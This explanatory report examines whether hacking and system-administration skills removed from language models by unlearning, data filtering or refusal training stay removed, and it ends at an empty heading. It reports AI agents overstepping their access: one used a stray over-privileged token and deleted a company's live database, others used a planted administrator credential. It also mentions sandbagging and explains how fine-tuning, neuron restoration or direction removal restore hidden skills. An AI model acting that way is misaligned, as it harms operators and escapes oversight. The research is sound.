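# Whether hacking and system-administration skills removed from an AI model stay removed

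## Access skills and the ways they can be taken out of a model

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files and change things on a computer. Companies use agents to write software, maintain databases and repair servers. Some of the skills that make an agent good at this work would also help it get into systems it was not meant to enter, either on its own initiative or at the request of someone with bad intentions. Developers can try to prevent this by removing those skills from the model. There are several ways to do so, but with any of them, a model that lacks a skill at release may regain it through further training or by working it out during a task.

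Access skills are the abilities an agent needs to gain entry to a computer system, or permissions on one, that its operators did not give it. Broadly, they are knowing how systems decide who may do what, noticing a flaw or a stray password, using it, and recovering when an attempt fails. They are a large part of hacking, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as exploiting weaknesses in a system to gain unauthorised access, disrupt it or extract information. Hacking also covers more than access skills. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides a cyberattack into gathering information about the target, finding weaknesses and building the means to exploit them, breaking in, and then keeping control of the machine undetected. Getting past a missing permission is often much simpler than that, and system administrators do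 it every day.

### A broken service on a test machine

Suppose a company gives an agent a test machine with a web service that has stopped working, and asks it to get the service running again. The agent tries to start the service and gets a permission error because the service's account cannot read one of its configuration files. A competent administrator would check who owns the file, guess that a recent update changed the ownership, correct it and try again. This is ordinary repair work, and the agent's instructions cover it.

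Now suppose the agent's account isn't allowed to change the file's ownership. The agent could stop and tell someone. But a colleague has left an administrator's password in a script in the next folder, and the agent will probably come across it while reading files to find the fault. Using the password takes one more command. Until then, the honest repair and the unauthorised one involve the same work. The difference is whether someone with the authority to do so allowed the last step, which depends on the company's arrangements and can't be worked out from technical knowledge alone.

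Human intruders exploit the same overlap. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that hackers backed by the Chinese state were compromising networks with administration tools already installed there, which let the hackers blend in with routine activity. Security people call this "living off the land". The *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*, which several agencies wrote for network defenders, reports it on Linux, macOS and cloud systems as well as Windows.

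AI agents have already responded to technical problems by using or seeking broader access, without being asked to attack anything and without needing specialist knowledge of attacks. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes an April 2026 case at a company called PocketOS. A coding agent working on a trial copy of the system encountered a mismatched credential. It found an access token with far too many rights in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database and the backups on that volume. The hosting provider had its own backups and recovered the data. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a milder case, in which an agent trying to install some add-ons responded to each technical failure with a more privileged operation. Over about nine minutes, it went from an install inside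 its own project to one for the whole machine, and finally to one that needed administrator rights, which the system blocked.

### Four parts of a skill

The agent's work in the example can be split into four parts, and a removal may affect only some of them.

| Part of the skill | In the example of the broken service |
|---|---|
| Facts | What a permission error means; that every file has an owner |
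| Procedures | The usual order of steps for checking a service's account and correcting a file's ownership |
| Diagnosis by trial | Changing one thing, reading the new error, choosing the next attempt from it |
| General reasoning | Concluding that a file which was readable yesterday and is not today points to last night's update |

A model can gain or lose knowledge and capabilities separately. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe knowledge, such as a particular fact or pattern, as tending to be localised. Capabilities arise from many pieces of knowledge working together, so they are spread across the whole model. They worry that a model could rebuild a lost ability to exploit security flaws by combining basic programming concepts. Li and colleagues make the converse point that a model may know the hazardous facts but lack the reasoning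 to put them in a working order.

Li and colleagues also infer that a model that does badly on questions about hazardous facts probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That inference looks shakier for a task like the broken service, because the model can find many of the facts on the machine. An error message includes the file's name, and the manual is usually installed on the same disk.

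### How a model comes by its skills

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network influence one another. Training adjusts these numbers in stages, which Bengio and colleagues describe in some detail.

Pre-training comes first and takes the most computing power. Over weeks or months, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, including the manuals and forum threads about permission errors, and the model picks up a broad base of information. Fine-tuning is further training of that base model on chosen data, such as a few thousand records of well-handled repairs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards outputs that succeed and penalises those that fail. For computing tasks, a program can often judge the output by checking whether the service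 now starts. An agent probably gets most of its practice in diagnosis by trial during reinforcement learning, since manuals seldom record failed attempts.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but it can still take in new material through its context window. The window is all the text the model can refer to while producing an answer, including the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the error messages it has received. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, calls this a "working memory", separate from the data the model was trained on. In current Claude models the window holds up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic's beginner's course *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates this to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent also fills some of the window itself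 by searching and reading before it acts.

### Kinds of removal

A removal is any attempt to make a model lack a skill, either by leaving material out of its training data or by changing the model after training.

In refusal training, which is easy to confuse with skill removal, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. When a user asks how to exploit the stray password, the model refuses, but it still has the skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, relays the argument that such training often amounts to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. People who find the right wording can get past the refusal and use those abilities.

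Unlearning goes further than refusals, using additional training or editing to try to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. According to Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Li and colleagues, the whole appeal of unlearning over refusals is that tricking the model into answering yields nothing if the knowledge is gone. Confirming that it is gone is harder, because the model may only have stopped showing knowledge its weights still hold. This is called suppression, and a set of exam questions may not distinguish it from real loss.

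It is also hard to decide which knowledge to remove. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that a developer worried about chemical weapons could hardly delete high-school chemistry, although the dangerous knowledge builds on it. Breaking into computers builds on knowledge of file permissions in much the same way. Li and colleagues tried to unlearn the material behind WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The model they examined most closely also lost a good deal of introductory computer security. They accept that such losses may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving approved security professionals the unaltered model.

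In data filtering, the developer removes material before pre-training so that the model never learns from it. This is appealing because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They read the evidence as showing that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering domain can give durable protection, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, does not. They leave hacking as an open question because it is so closely intertwined with defensive security. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), nobody yet understands which types of capability the method works for. Some of the best-known results concern subjects other than hacking. For example,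 Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as their test case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

The developer can also leave certain tasks out of reinforcement learning. The model may then have read about break-ins without practising one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, but the model still got substantially better at them as it became more capable overall. The document refers to training in general, not specifically to reinforcement learning.

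These methods target some of the four parts of the skill better than others. Unlearning and data filtering both start from a collection of documents, so they work best on facts and written procedures. Leaving tasks out of reinforcement learning is aimed at diagnosis by trial, but its effect is limited because an agent that practises on any kind of broken software learns to read an error and try again. Developers can't use any of these methods to remove general reasoning, because the agent would no longer be useful without it.

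### Three routes of return

An outsider can put a removed skill back if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, run it and train it further. The return of a removed skill through further training is called relearning. Casper and colleagues say that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the realistic aim is to make this onerous. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Li and colleagues state that their work does not address relearning in open models.

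The second route is the developer's own later training, and no one has to intend harm. Bengio and colleagues describe how companies keep models current by fine-tuning them repeatedly, so that capabilities accumulate from one round to the next. A company that trains its agent on thousands of repaired services is teaching it about permissions, whether it means to or not. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether later data that is clean and separate from the forbidden material can still give a model the forbidden capability. A developer who keeps the weights private can follow Li and colleagues and apply the unlearning immediately before serving the model. The developer must then repeat the removal and its tests after every update.

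The remaining route is rebuilding at run time, in which an agent works out a missing skill during a task, from documents, error messages and trial, while its weights stay the same. An agent that has lost every fact about file permissions can still read the error, open the manual and try what it finds there. Unlike relearning, this doesn't require access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, only a task and something to read. The agent would normally lose what it worked out when the session ends and the context window is cleared, but many products now let agents write notes that they can read in later sessions. Barez and colleagues raise a related worry, that models might gradually reconstruct removed capabilities through continued operation. They note that the usual tests are run just after unlearning and provide little evidence about longer periods.

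### Being unable and being disinclined

Much of the interest in removal comes from the argument that a model is safe to deploy, whatever its inclinations, if it could not gain entry to systems outside its remit even when it or its user tried. This can be called the inability argument.

Li and colleagues rely on a version of this argument when they write that unlearned models lack the knowledge a malicious user would need, even after that user has broken through the refusals. The argument is attractive because nobody has to find out what the model would choose to do. But the developer tests the model before deployment, and the argument works only if the result stays true for as long as anyone uses the model. If a later update restores the skill, the argument fails, quite possibly without anyone noticing. For an open-weight model, the skill has to stay removed indefinitely, no matter who fine-tunes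 a copy.

The argument also depends on the model lacking the skill, rather than having it and not being inclined to use it. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do and how well, and alignment as its propensity to use them as people intend. Kaya and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment in which they gave agents built on small open-weight models a set of database tasks under restricted permissions, and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Agents saw the credential in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database had denied them something. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential, and Gemma-4-12B in the other four, out of 34.

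In the 82 trials where agents left the credential alone, they had it in front of them, and logging in with it is not difficult. They probably held back partly because they were not inclined to use it, though some may not have recognised it or had any use for it. Kaya and colleagues made these counts after the fact and treat them as exploratory. In the one task they had designed around the credential, no agent found it in 288 trials. In 127 of those trials, agents were willing to guess at administrator accounts, but the database's permissions blocked every guess.

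A model that scores low may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and decline to use it. It may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on a test, possibly to avoid further restrictions. A developer cannot easily tell these cases apart from the score alone, and only a real lack of the skill supports the inability argument.

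## What unlearning changes inside a model and what it leaves

Researchers usually judge whether unlearning has removed hacking knowledge from a model by its score on WMDP-cyber, and several methods lower that score to about the level of guessing. But researchers who examined the internals of unlearned models have often found that the knowledge was still in the weights and that the training had mostly interfered with the model's ability to use it.

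### What WMDP-cyber measures

WMDP-cyber makes up a little over half of WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions by Li and colleagues that also covers biology and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions that attacker might run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Every question has four answer choices, so guessing scores about 25%.

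A public exam on dangerous material would help attackers, so Li and colleagues ask about related knowledge instead, such as a precursor, a neighbouring topic or one component of a weapon. The cyber questions cover, for example, what a fragment of code does, how to interpret a network packet, or what a well-known security tool is for. A few involve very simple exploits. The questions lean towards offensive knowledge so that unlearning it does less damage to defenders.

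Li and colleagues report that models with lower WMDP scores were also less capable of helping with malicious use. But answering WMDP's multiple-choice questions is very different from diagnosing the broken service on the test machine. The model only has to pick the right answer from four options. It has no machine to act on, gets no error message when it chooses badly, and can't try again. The score therefore measures knowledge of facts fairly well, procedures and code reading to some extent, and diagnosis by trial hardly at all.

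### How the unlearning algorithms work

Common unlearning algorithms use two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and might include write-ups on exploiting software flaws. The retain set contains ordinary text that the model should handle exactly as before.

Unlearning methods differ in which part of the model's processing they target. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation, and passes the list through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model). Each layer adjusts the numbers, and the model predicts the next token from the final list. Researchers treat the list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they talk about pushing activations in a "direction".

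Li and colleagues introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) together with the benchmark. RMU alters the activations partway through the model, without using the model's final answers.

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks one layer, and draws a random direction that stays the same throughout.
2. The model in training reads forget text. The program measures how far its activations at that layer are from a distant point in the random direction.
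3. Both models read retain text, and the program measures how far apart their activations are.
4. The program adjusts the weights to shrink both distances, then repeats the process with new text.

The quantity it tries to make small is a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x_f|}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x_r|}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

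$x_f$ is a passage from the forget set and $x_r$ is one from the retain set. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over such passages, $t$ is a token, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in a passage. $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at the chosen layer in the model being trained, whose current weights are $\theta$, and $h_0(t)$ is the activation at the same layer in the frozen copy. The vector $u$ has length 1 and points in the random direction, and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance. $\alpha$ sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving the model's activations on ordinary text.

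In two dimensions, for example, if $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, the target is (6, 8). A token of forget text whose activation is (1, 2) then adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the sum, and training moves the activation towards the target. A token of retain text with the same activation adds nothing if the frozen copy's activation there is also (1, 2).

This formula contains no facts, so the model can achieve a low loss by detecting the topic and replacing its activation with something useless. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the result as flooding the model with "junk" when it processes hazardous text, which makes it incoherent. In Li and colleagues' version, training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, so anything stored in the later layers remains intact.

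Gradient ascent is much simpler. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the next token of a text more likely, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the next token less likely for text in the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, so it keeps changing the weights after that text has become unlikely and starts to damage the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is meant to fix this by comparing the model with its original version. Let $r$ be the probability the model now assigns to a passage it should forget, divided by the probability the original assigned to it. NPO minimises $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, where the constant $\beta$ controls how soon the push to forget weakens as $r$ falls. At the start, $r$ is 1 and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With $\beta$ set to 1, it is about a fiftieth as strong once the passage is a hundred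 times less likely. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original and adjusts for passage length. Even so, *Red teaming LLM unlearning* says it is difficult to make a model forget with either gradient ascent or NPO without degrading its general ability.

TAR (tampering attack resistance) is designed to make removed skills harder to restore by retraining the model. The developer repeatedly simulates attacks by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forbidden material, then adjusts the original so that those attacks recover less.

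### Suppression and erasure

None of these procedures checks whether the information has left the weights. If it has been erased, the only way to get it back is to supply it again. If the training has only suppressed it, a change to the model or the prompt may be enough to bring it out.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that erasure is a stricter standard than the ones researchers had mostly used. A model may resist all known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, until someone finds a new one. The post's preferred test uses fine-tuning to show how easily the knowledge comes back. The evidence in this section comes instead from reading or adjusting the model's internals.

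Li and colleagues ran one such test on RMU using linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a piece of information, such as the right answer, from a model's activations. Neither the probes nor adversarial prompts recovered the unlearned knowledge, which looked like good evidence of removal at the time. But if RMU has obscured the activations with noise, a probe might fail because of the noise even if the knowledge is still in the model.

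*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* sets out a way to check. One runs the original and the unlearned model on the same hazardous prompts and averages the difference between their activations at the last token. This gives an estimate of the junk direction, $\hat{u}$. One then runs the unlearned model again and removes that direction from each activation $h$ as it goes:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

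The operation deletes one component of the activation and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't add any knowledge of hacking. If correct answers return, the model already had that knowledge.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested several methods this way. Removing a direction raised benchmark accuracy for some of them, while removing random directions had no significant effect and scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, stayed flat. Removing the direction associated with refusals had not produced such a gain, which suggests that those models were not just refusing to answer. Recovery was not confirmed for two methods, GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and a variant of NPO. These two methods may have erased the knowledge, or the damage they caused may be too spread out to undo by removing one direction.

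*Erase or Hide?* (2025) measured how much individual neurons, the small units within each layer, pushed a model towards the target knowledge or away from it. After unlearning, the push towards the knowledge survived, though erasure should have weakened it. The push away grew, as if the training had added new neurons to suppress the old ones.

### Twenty-three unlearned models

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is the most detailed study of hacking knowledge so far. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original.

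When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector $w$ to the activation $h$, multiplied by $a(x)$, which is how strongly the neuron fired on the text $x$: $h \leftarrow h + a(x)\,w$. A researcher can therefore study both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds when it does.

Shone and Dunlap studied public checkpoints (saved copies of models) in which other people had used unlearning to remove the WMDP-cyber material. There were 23, according to the Latin American news site Infobae's article *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The unlearning looked successful on the usual test, with accuracy falling towards chance while general performance held up.

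The usual test shows the model a question with the options labelled A to D and looks at which letter it picks. Shone and Dunlap took away the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. For a question $q$ and an answer made of tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$, the probability of the whole text is a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

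Scored this way, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the text of the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right, even though they could no longer give the correct letter.

This is strong evidence, though not quite conclusive by itself. Exam writers often phrase the right answer more carefully than the wrong ones, so a language model might pick it from its phrasing alone. This objection applies less to the experiments on the models' internals.

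### How the knowledge gets hidden

Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms. One appears in the methods that score best on the standard test. Infobae reports that in these methods, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but remain weak on other text. This adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare it to a backdoor, a hidden change in behaviour set off by a particular trigger, which here is the topic. RMU's loss comes close to specifying such a mechanism, since it penalises normal activations on one kind of text and abnormal activations on everything else.

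With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model instead seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. Neurons that were already active on all kinds of text become 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with TAR, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The damage extends to unrelated text, which fits the complaint that gradient ascent and NPO reduce a model's general ability.

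To test whether the altered neurons were responsible, Shone and Dunlap restored some of them to their state before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen of a model's about 460,000 neurons was enough to make some of the lost correct answers rank first again. Restoring neurons chosen at random did almost nothing, so the effect depended on which neurons were restored.

It seems unlikely that the restored neurons hold the facts themselves. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that it took 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. A few dozen neurons could hardly hold the answers to a large set of exam questions, so the restored neurons probably work more like a switch.

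The same report describes a test in which Shone and Dunlap removed one direction from the activations of models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. CUT is presumably the method that, according to Li and colleagues' summary of WMDP, lowered scores to random chance while leaving general knowledge nearly untouched. Removing the direction raised the share of questions on which these models ranked the correct answer first from 32%–47% to 72%–84%.

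Those starting figures affect how to interpret the results for the nine models that did not pass the answer-text test. If the percentages refer to the same questions, a model at 32% or 47% would fall short of "most" and count among the nine, even though it had the answers to a large majority of the questions. Some of the nine may have lost the knowledge, but failing the test isn't enough to show it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

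### Why training tends to hide rather than erase

The way researchers use the benchmark may be part of the reason. An unlearning method trains on the forget set, but WMDP-cyber covers the whole subject, including facts missing from the forget set. If a method erased exactly what was in those documents, the model could still answer the remaining questions, and the method would look like a failure. A method that makes the model garble anything resembling cybersecurity would score very well. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap suspect real erasure might score poorly on today's tests for roughly this reason. They also doubt that a trained model can fully forget cybersecurity facts that aren't in the forget set, and suggest separating the dangerous material during the original training instead.

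Facts also share parts of the model. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove the model's knowledge of the program would also weaken its knowledge of who wrote the Gospel.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, think unlearning can work around this kind of sharing. They agree that current techniques consistently fail to remove dangerous knowledge. Their method identifies the patterns that many different texts have in common and removes them from the calculation before updating the weights, so that the update affects only what is specific to the target facts. If this works, it makes erasing chosen facts more practical,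 but it doesn't obviously help with related facts that nobody listed.

Models can pass tests of forgetting while still retaining the information, and this isn't limited to hacking. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten specific information until the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. They recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). The study did not test hacking skill.

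### From exam answers to real systems

Shone and Dunlap studied public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. The figure of 460,000 neurons matches Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. A larger model might store the same facts with more redundancy, which would make them harder to erase, or it might separate topics more cleanly, which would make them easier to erase, and the 23 checkpoints aren't enough to tell which.

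These multiple-choice results are also weak evidence about attacks, because nobody asked the models to carry one out. Ranking the right answer first among four is far easier than writing a working exploit, and a model whose activations fill with noise whenever it reads about hacking may be useless to an attacker until someone removes the noise. Anyone with the weights can try to remove it. Suppression may protect better when users can only send prompts to a company's server, since they cannot restore neurons or delete directions, if it also withstands clever prompting. It may be weaker in models that reason in writing before they answer. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) cites evidence that these models can leave traces of the knowledge in their intermediate steps even when the final answer omits it.

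Noise that depends on the topic may also fail to block access skills, because it interferes only when the text looks like cybersecurity. An agent repairing the broken service reads logs, configuration files and a colleague's script, and much of that looks like ordinary administration. Nobody has tested whether the noise would start at all, or start early enough to stop the agent from using the stray password.

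## How light fine-tuning brings unlearned skills back

Shone and Dunlap brought hidden answers back by finding the altered neurons and restoring them. Fine-tuning can have much the same effect even if no one knows which neurons were altered, because each training step adjusts the weights that keep the model from producing the right output. If a little of this training is enough, anyone with the weights can undo unlearning, and a developer could undo it by accident in a routine update.

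Soon after WMDP appeared, researchers found that light fine-tuning could restore unlearned knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, did this with small amounts of loosely related text. For example, public medical articles brought back knowledge about biological weapons. Later that year, Łucki, Wei and colleagues reported in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge in models unlearned with RMU. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, undid leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. Pre-training takes many thousands of steps.

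### Measuring how much comes back

The recovery fraction is the share of the performance lost in unlearning that later training restores:

$$R=\frac{\text{relearned}-\text{unlearned}}{\text{original}-\text{unlearned}}$$

It is 0 if nothing returns and 1 if everything does. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, provide the scores for a worked example. They gave eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same brief fine-tuning on fifty documents from the forget set. The original model scored 44.2% on WMDP-cyber. RMU lowered this to 25.9%, and the fine-tuning raised it to 44.1%:

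$$R=\frac{44.1-25.9}{44.2-25.9}=\frac{18.2}{18.3}\approx 0.99$$

Out of 1,987 questions, the model went from about 878 right answers to 514 and back to about 876.

Some papers instead report relearned accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. On a four-choice exam, this can make a model look as if it has recovered when it hasn't. The RMU model had 59% of the original accuracy (25.9 out of 44.2) before anyone fine-tuned it, because guessing scores 25%. A model that regained 88% of the original accuracy would score 38.9%, a recovery fraction of 0.71.

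The recovery fraction becomes erratic when unlearning removes very little. Ataee and Triantafillou also tested DPO, a method that trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". It lowered the WMDP-cyber score only to 39.3%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 45.3%. The recovery fraction is 1.22, which can't mean that the model recovered more than it had lost. Dividing a small gain by a small loss can produce a large ratio, so the fraction is best read alongside the three scores it comes from.

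### Telling recovery from fresh learning

Even a recovery fraction near 1 doesn't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning. The fine-tuning documents might contain the answers, and the model may have learned the subject from scratch. Fifty documents probably don't cover the several hundred questions that the RMU model can answer again, but it's better to design the experiment to rule this out.

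Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to test whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They collect facts the model knows that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of various events. They unlearn all of these facts, fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Knowing the dates of other events doesn't help anyone decide whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the model answers correctly on the held-out dates after training on the others, those dates must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

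The design rests on a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, someone with the weights and unlimited skill at reading them could do no better than a coin toss between 1948 and 1949. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that this condition fails. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some of them doesn't bring out the others.

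Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference (called GradDiff in the previous section). The facts came from three sets that the model had learned in pre-training: dates, general-knowledge questions and a cleaned-up version of WMDP. They limited each method to a 5% loss of accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the held-out facts. This is a share of original accuracy, so the corresponding recovery fractions would be somewhat lower, but it is still a poor result for unlearning. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When they strengthened RMU on the dates until accuracy on the retained material had fallen to 25%, retraining still produced high accuracy on the held-out dates.

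Deeb and Roger checked their method with invented birthdays. Retraining a model that had never seen any of them raised its accuracy on the held-out birthdays to at most 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the retraining itself teaches little about facts it doesn't include. Unlearning succeeded only when they first taught a model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. After retraining, models unlearned with gradient difference or wrong answers had less than 35% of the original accuracy, though RMU again failed. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short fine-tuning run are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. Since a model learns most of its hacking knowledge in pre-training, tests that use invented facts may overstate how well an unlearning method removes that knowledge.

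The held-out design doesn't extend easily from facts to skills. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that doesn't split neatly into independent pieces, and they left the skill-based questions out of their version of WMDP. Repairing the broken service is also such a skill, because practice with one permission error helps with the next.

For skills, researchers can instead give the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it is probably drawing on something it kept. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Distance Is Not Enough*, but with fictional biographies rather than a skill. They fine-tuned small Llama models on a mixture of biographies to be forgotten and biographies to be kept. A model that had never seen the biographies to be forgotten barely improved at reproducing them, from 0.064 to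 0.071 on their scale, while a model unlearned with RMU went from 0.105 to 0.742. These biographies had also entered the model by fine-tuning, so facts added that way are not always easy to remove.

### What returns on hacking questions

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the held-out design to WMDP-cyber. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% on their selection of questions. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and retraining on other questions raised it to 54.6%, a recovery fraction of 0.90. This is probably the best evidence that hacking facts survive RMU and return with light training, because the retraining did not supply the answers.

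Ataee and Triantafillou compared more methods but did not hold facts out. Their original model scored 44.2% on WMDP-cyber and 65.7% on general knowledge.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-cyber after unlearning | WMDP-cyber after relearning | Recovery fraction | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 44.1% | 0.99 | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU (a variant of RMU) | 25.6% | 44.2% | 1.00 | 61.4% |
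| NPO | 27.6% | 42.9% | 0.92 | 62.9% |
| SimNPO | 27.3% | 42.5% | 0.90 | 60.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.6% | 26.6% | 0.00 | 26.8% |
| Gradient difference | 26.6% | 24.4% | −0.13 | 24.0% |
| LoKU+FILA (a method that trains small add-on weights) | 23.5% | 24.4% | 0.04 | 25.3% |

Every method in the table that left the model usable lost at least nine-tenths of its effect on the hacking questions. The RMU model regained an average of 27 percentage points across biology and cyber, mostly in biology, because it had known more biology to begin with. After RMU, another small model, Zephyr-7B, regained an average of about 28 points, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B regained 18.

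Fine-tuning on text about one subject can also restore knowledge of another. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, studied relatives of RMU that steer the model's activations on hazardous text. They trained models to unlearn biology and hacking together, then fine-tuned them on five passages from the biology forget set. In a model steered in a random direction, the WMDP-cyber score rose from 25.3% to 33.6%, against an original 43.3%, a recovery fraction of 0.46. The effect was stronger in the other direction. Five passages about hacking raised the biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%, against an original 63.9%.

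Papers on biology are unlikely to explain how to exploit a software flaw, so the model can hardly have learned hacking from them. More likely, the joint unlearning hid both subjects with a shared mechanism, and training on either subject weakens it. But the effect depended on the unlearning method. When the researchers had steered the activations in a meaningful direction, such as one associated with truthful answers, training on the same biology passages did not raise the hacking score. In three models where they had removed a meaningful direction instead of adding one, the score rose by 7 to 10 points.

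Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why so little training is enough. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget text and ranked the directions along which these vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the model along these, and relearning then reversed the changes, often by more than 90%. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning undoes after $T$ steps is roughly

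$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose training has continued until $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ equals 3 for a dominant direction. Relearning has then undone 95% of the change there. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has undone about 3%. The dominant directions carry what many texts have in common, so almost any sample of forget text pushes the model back the same way.

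### Models too damaged to relearn

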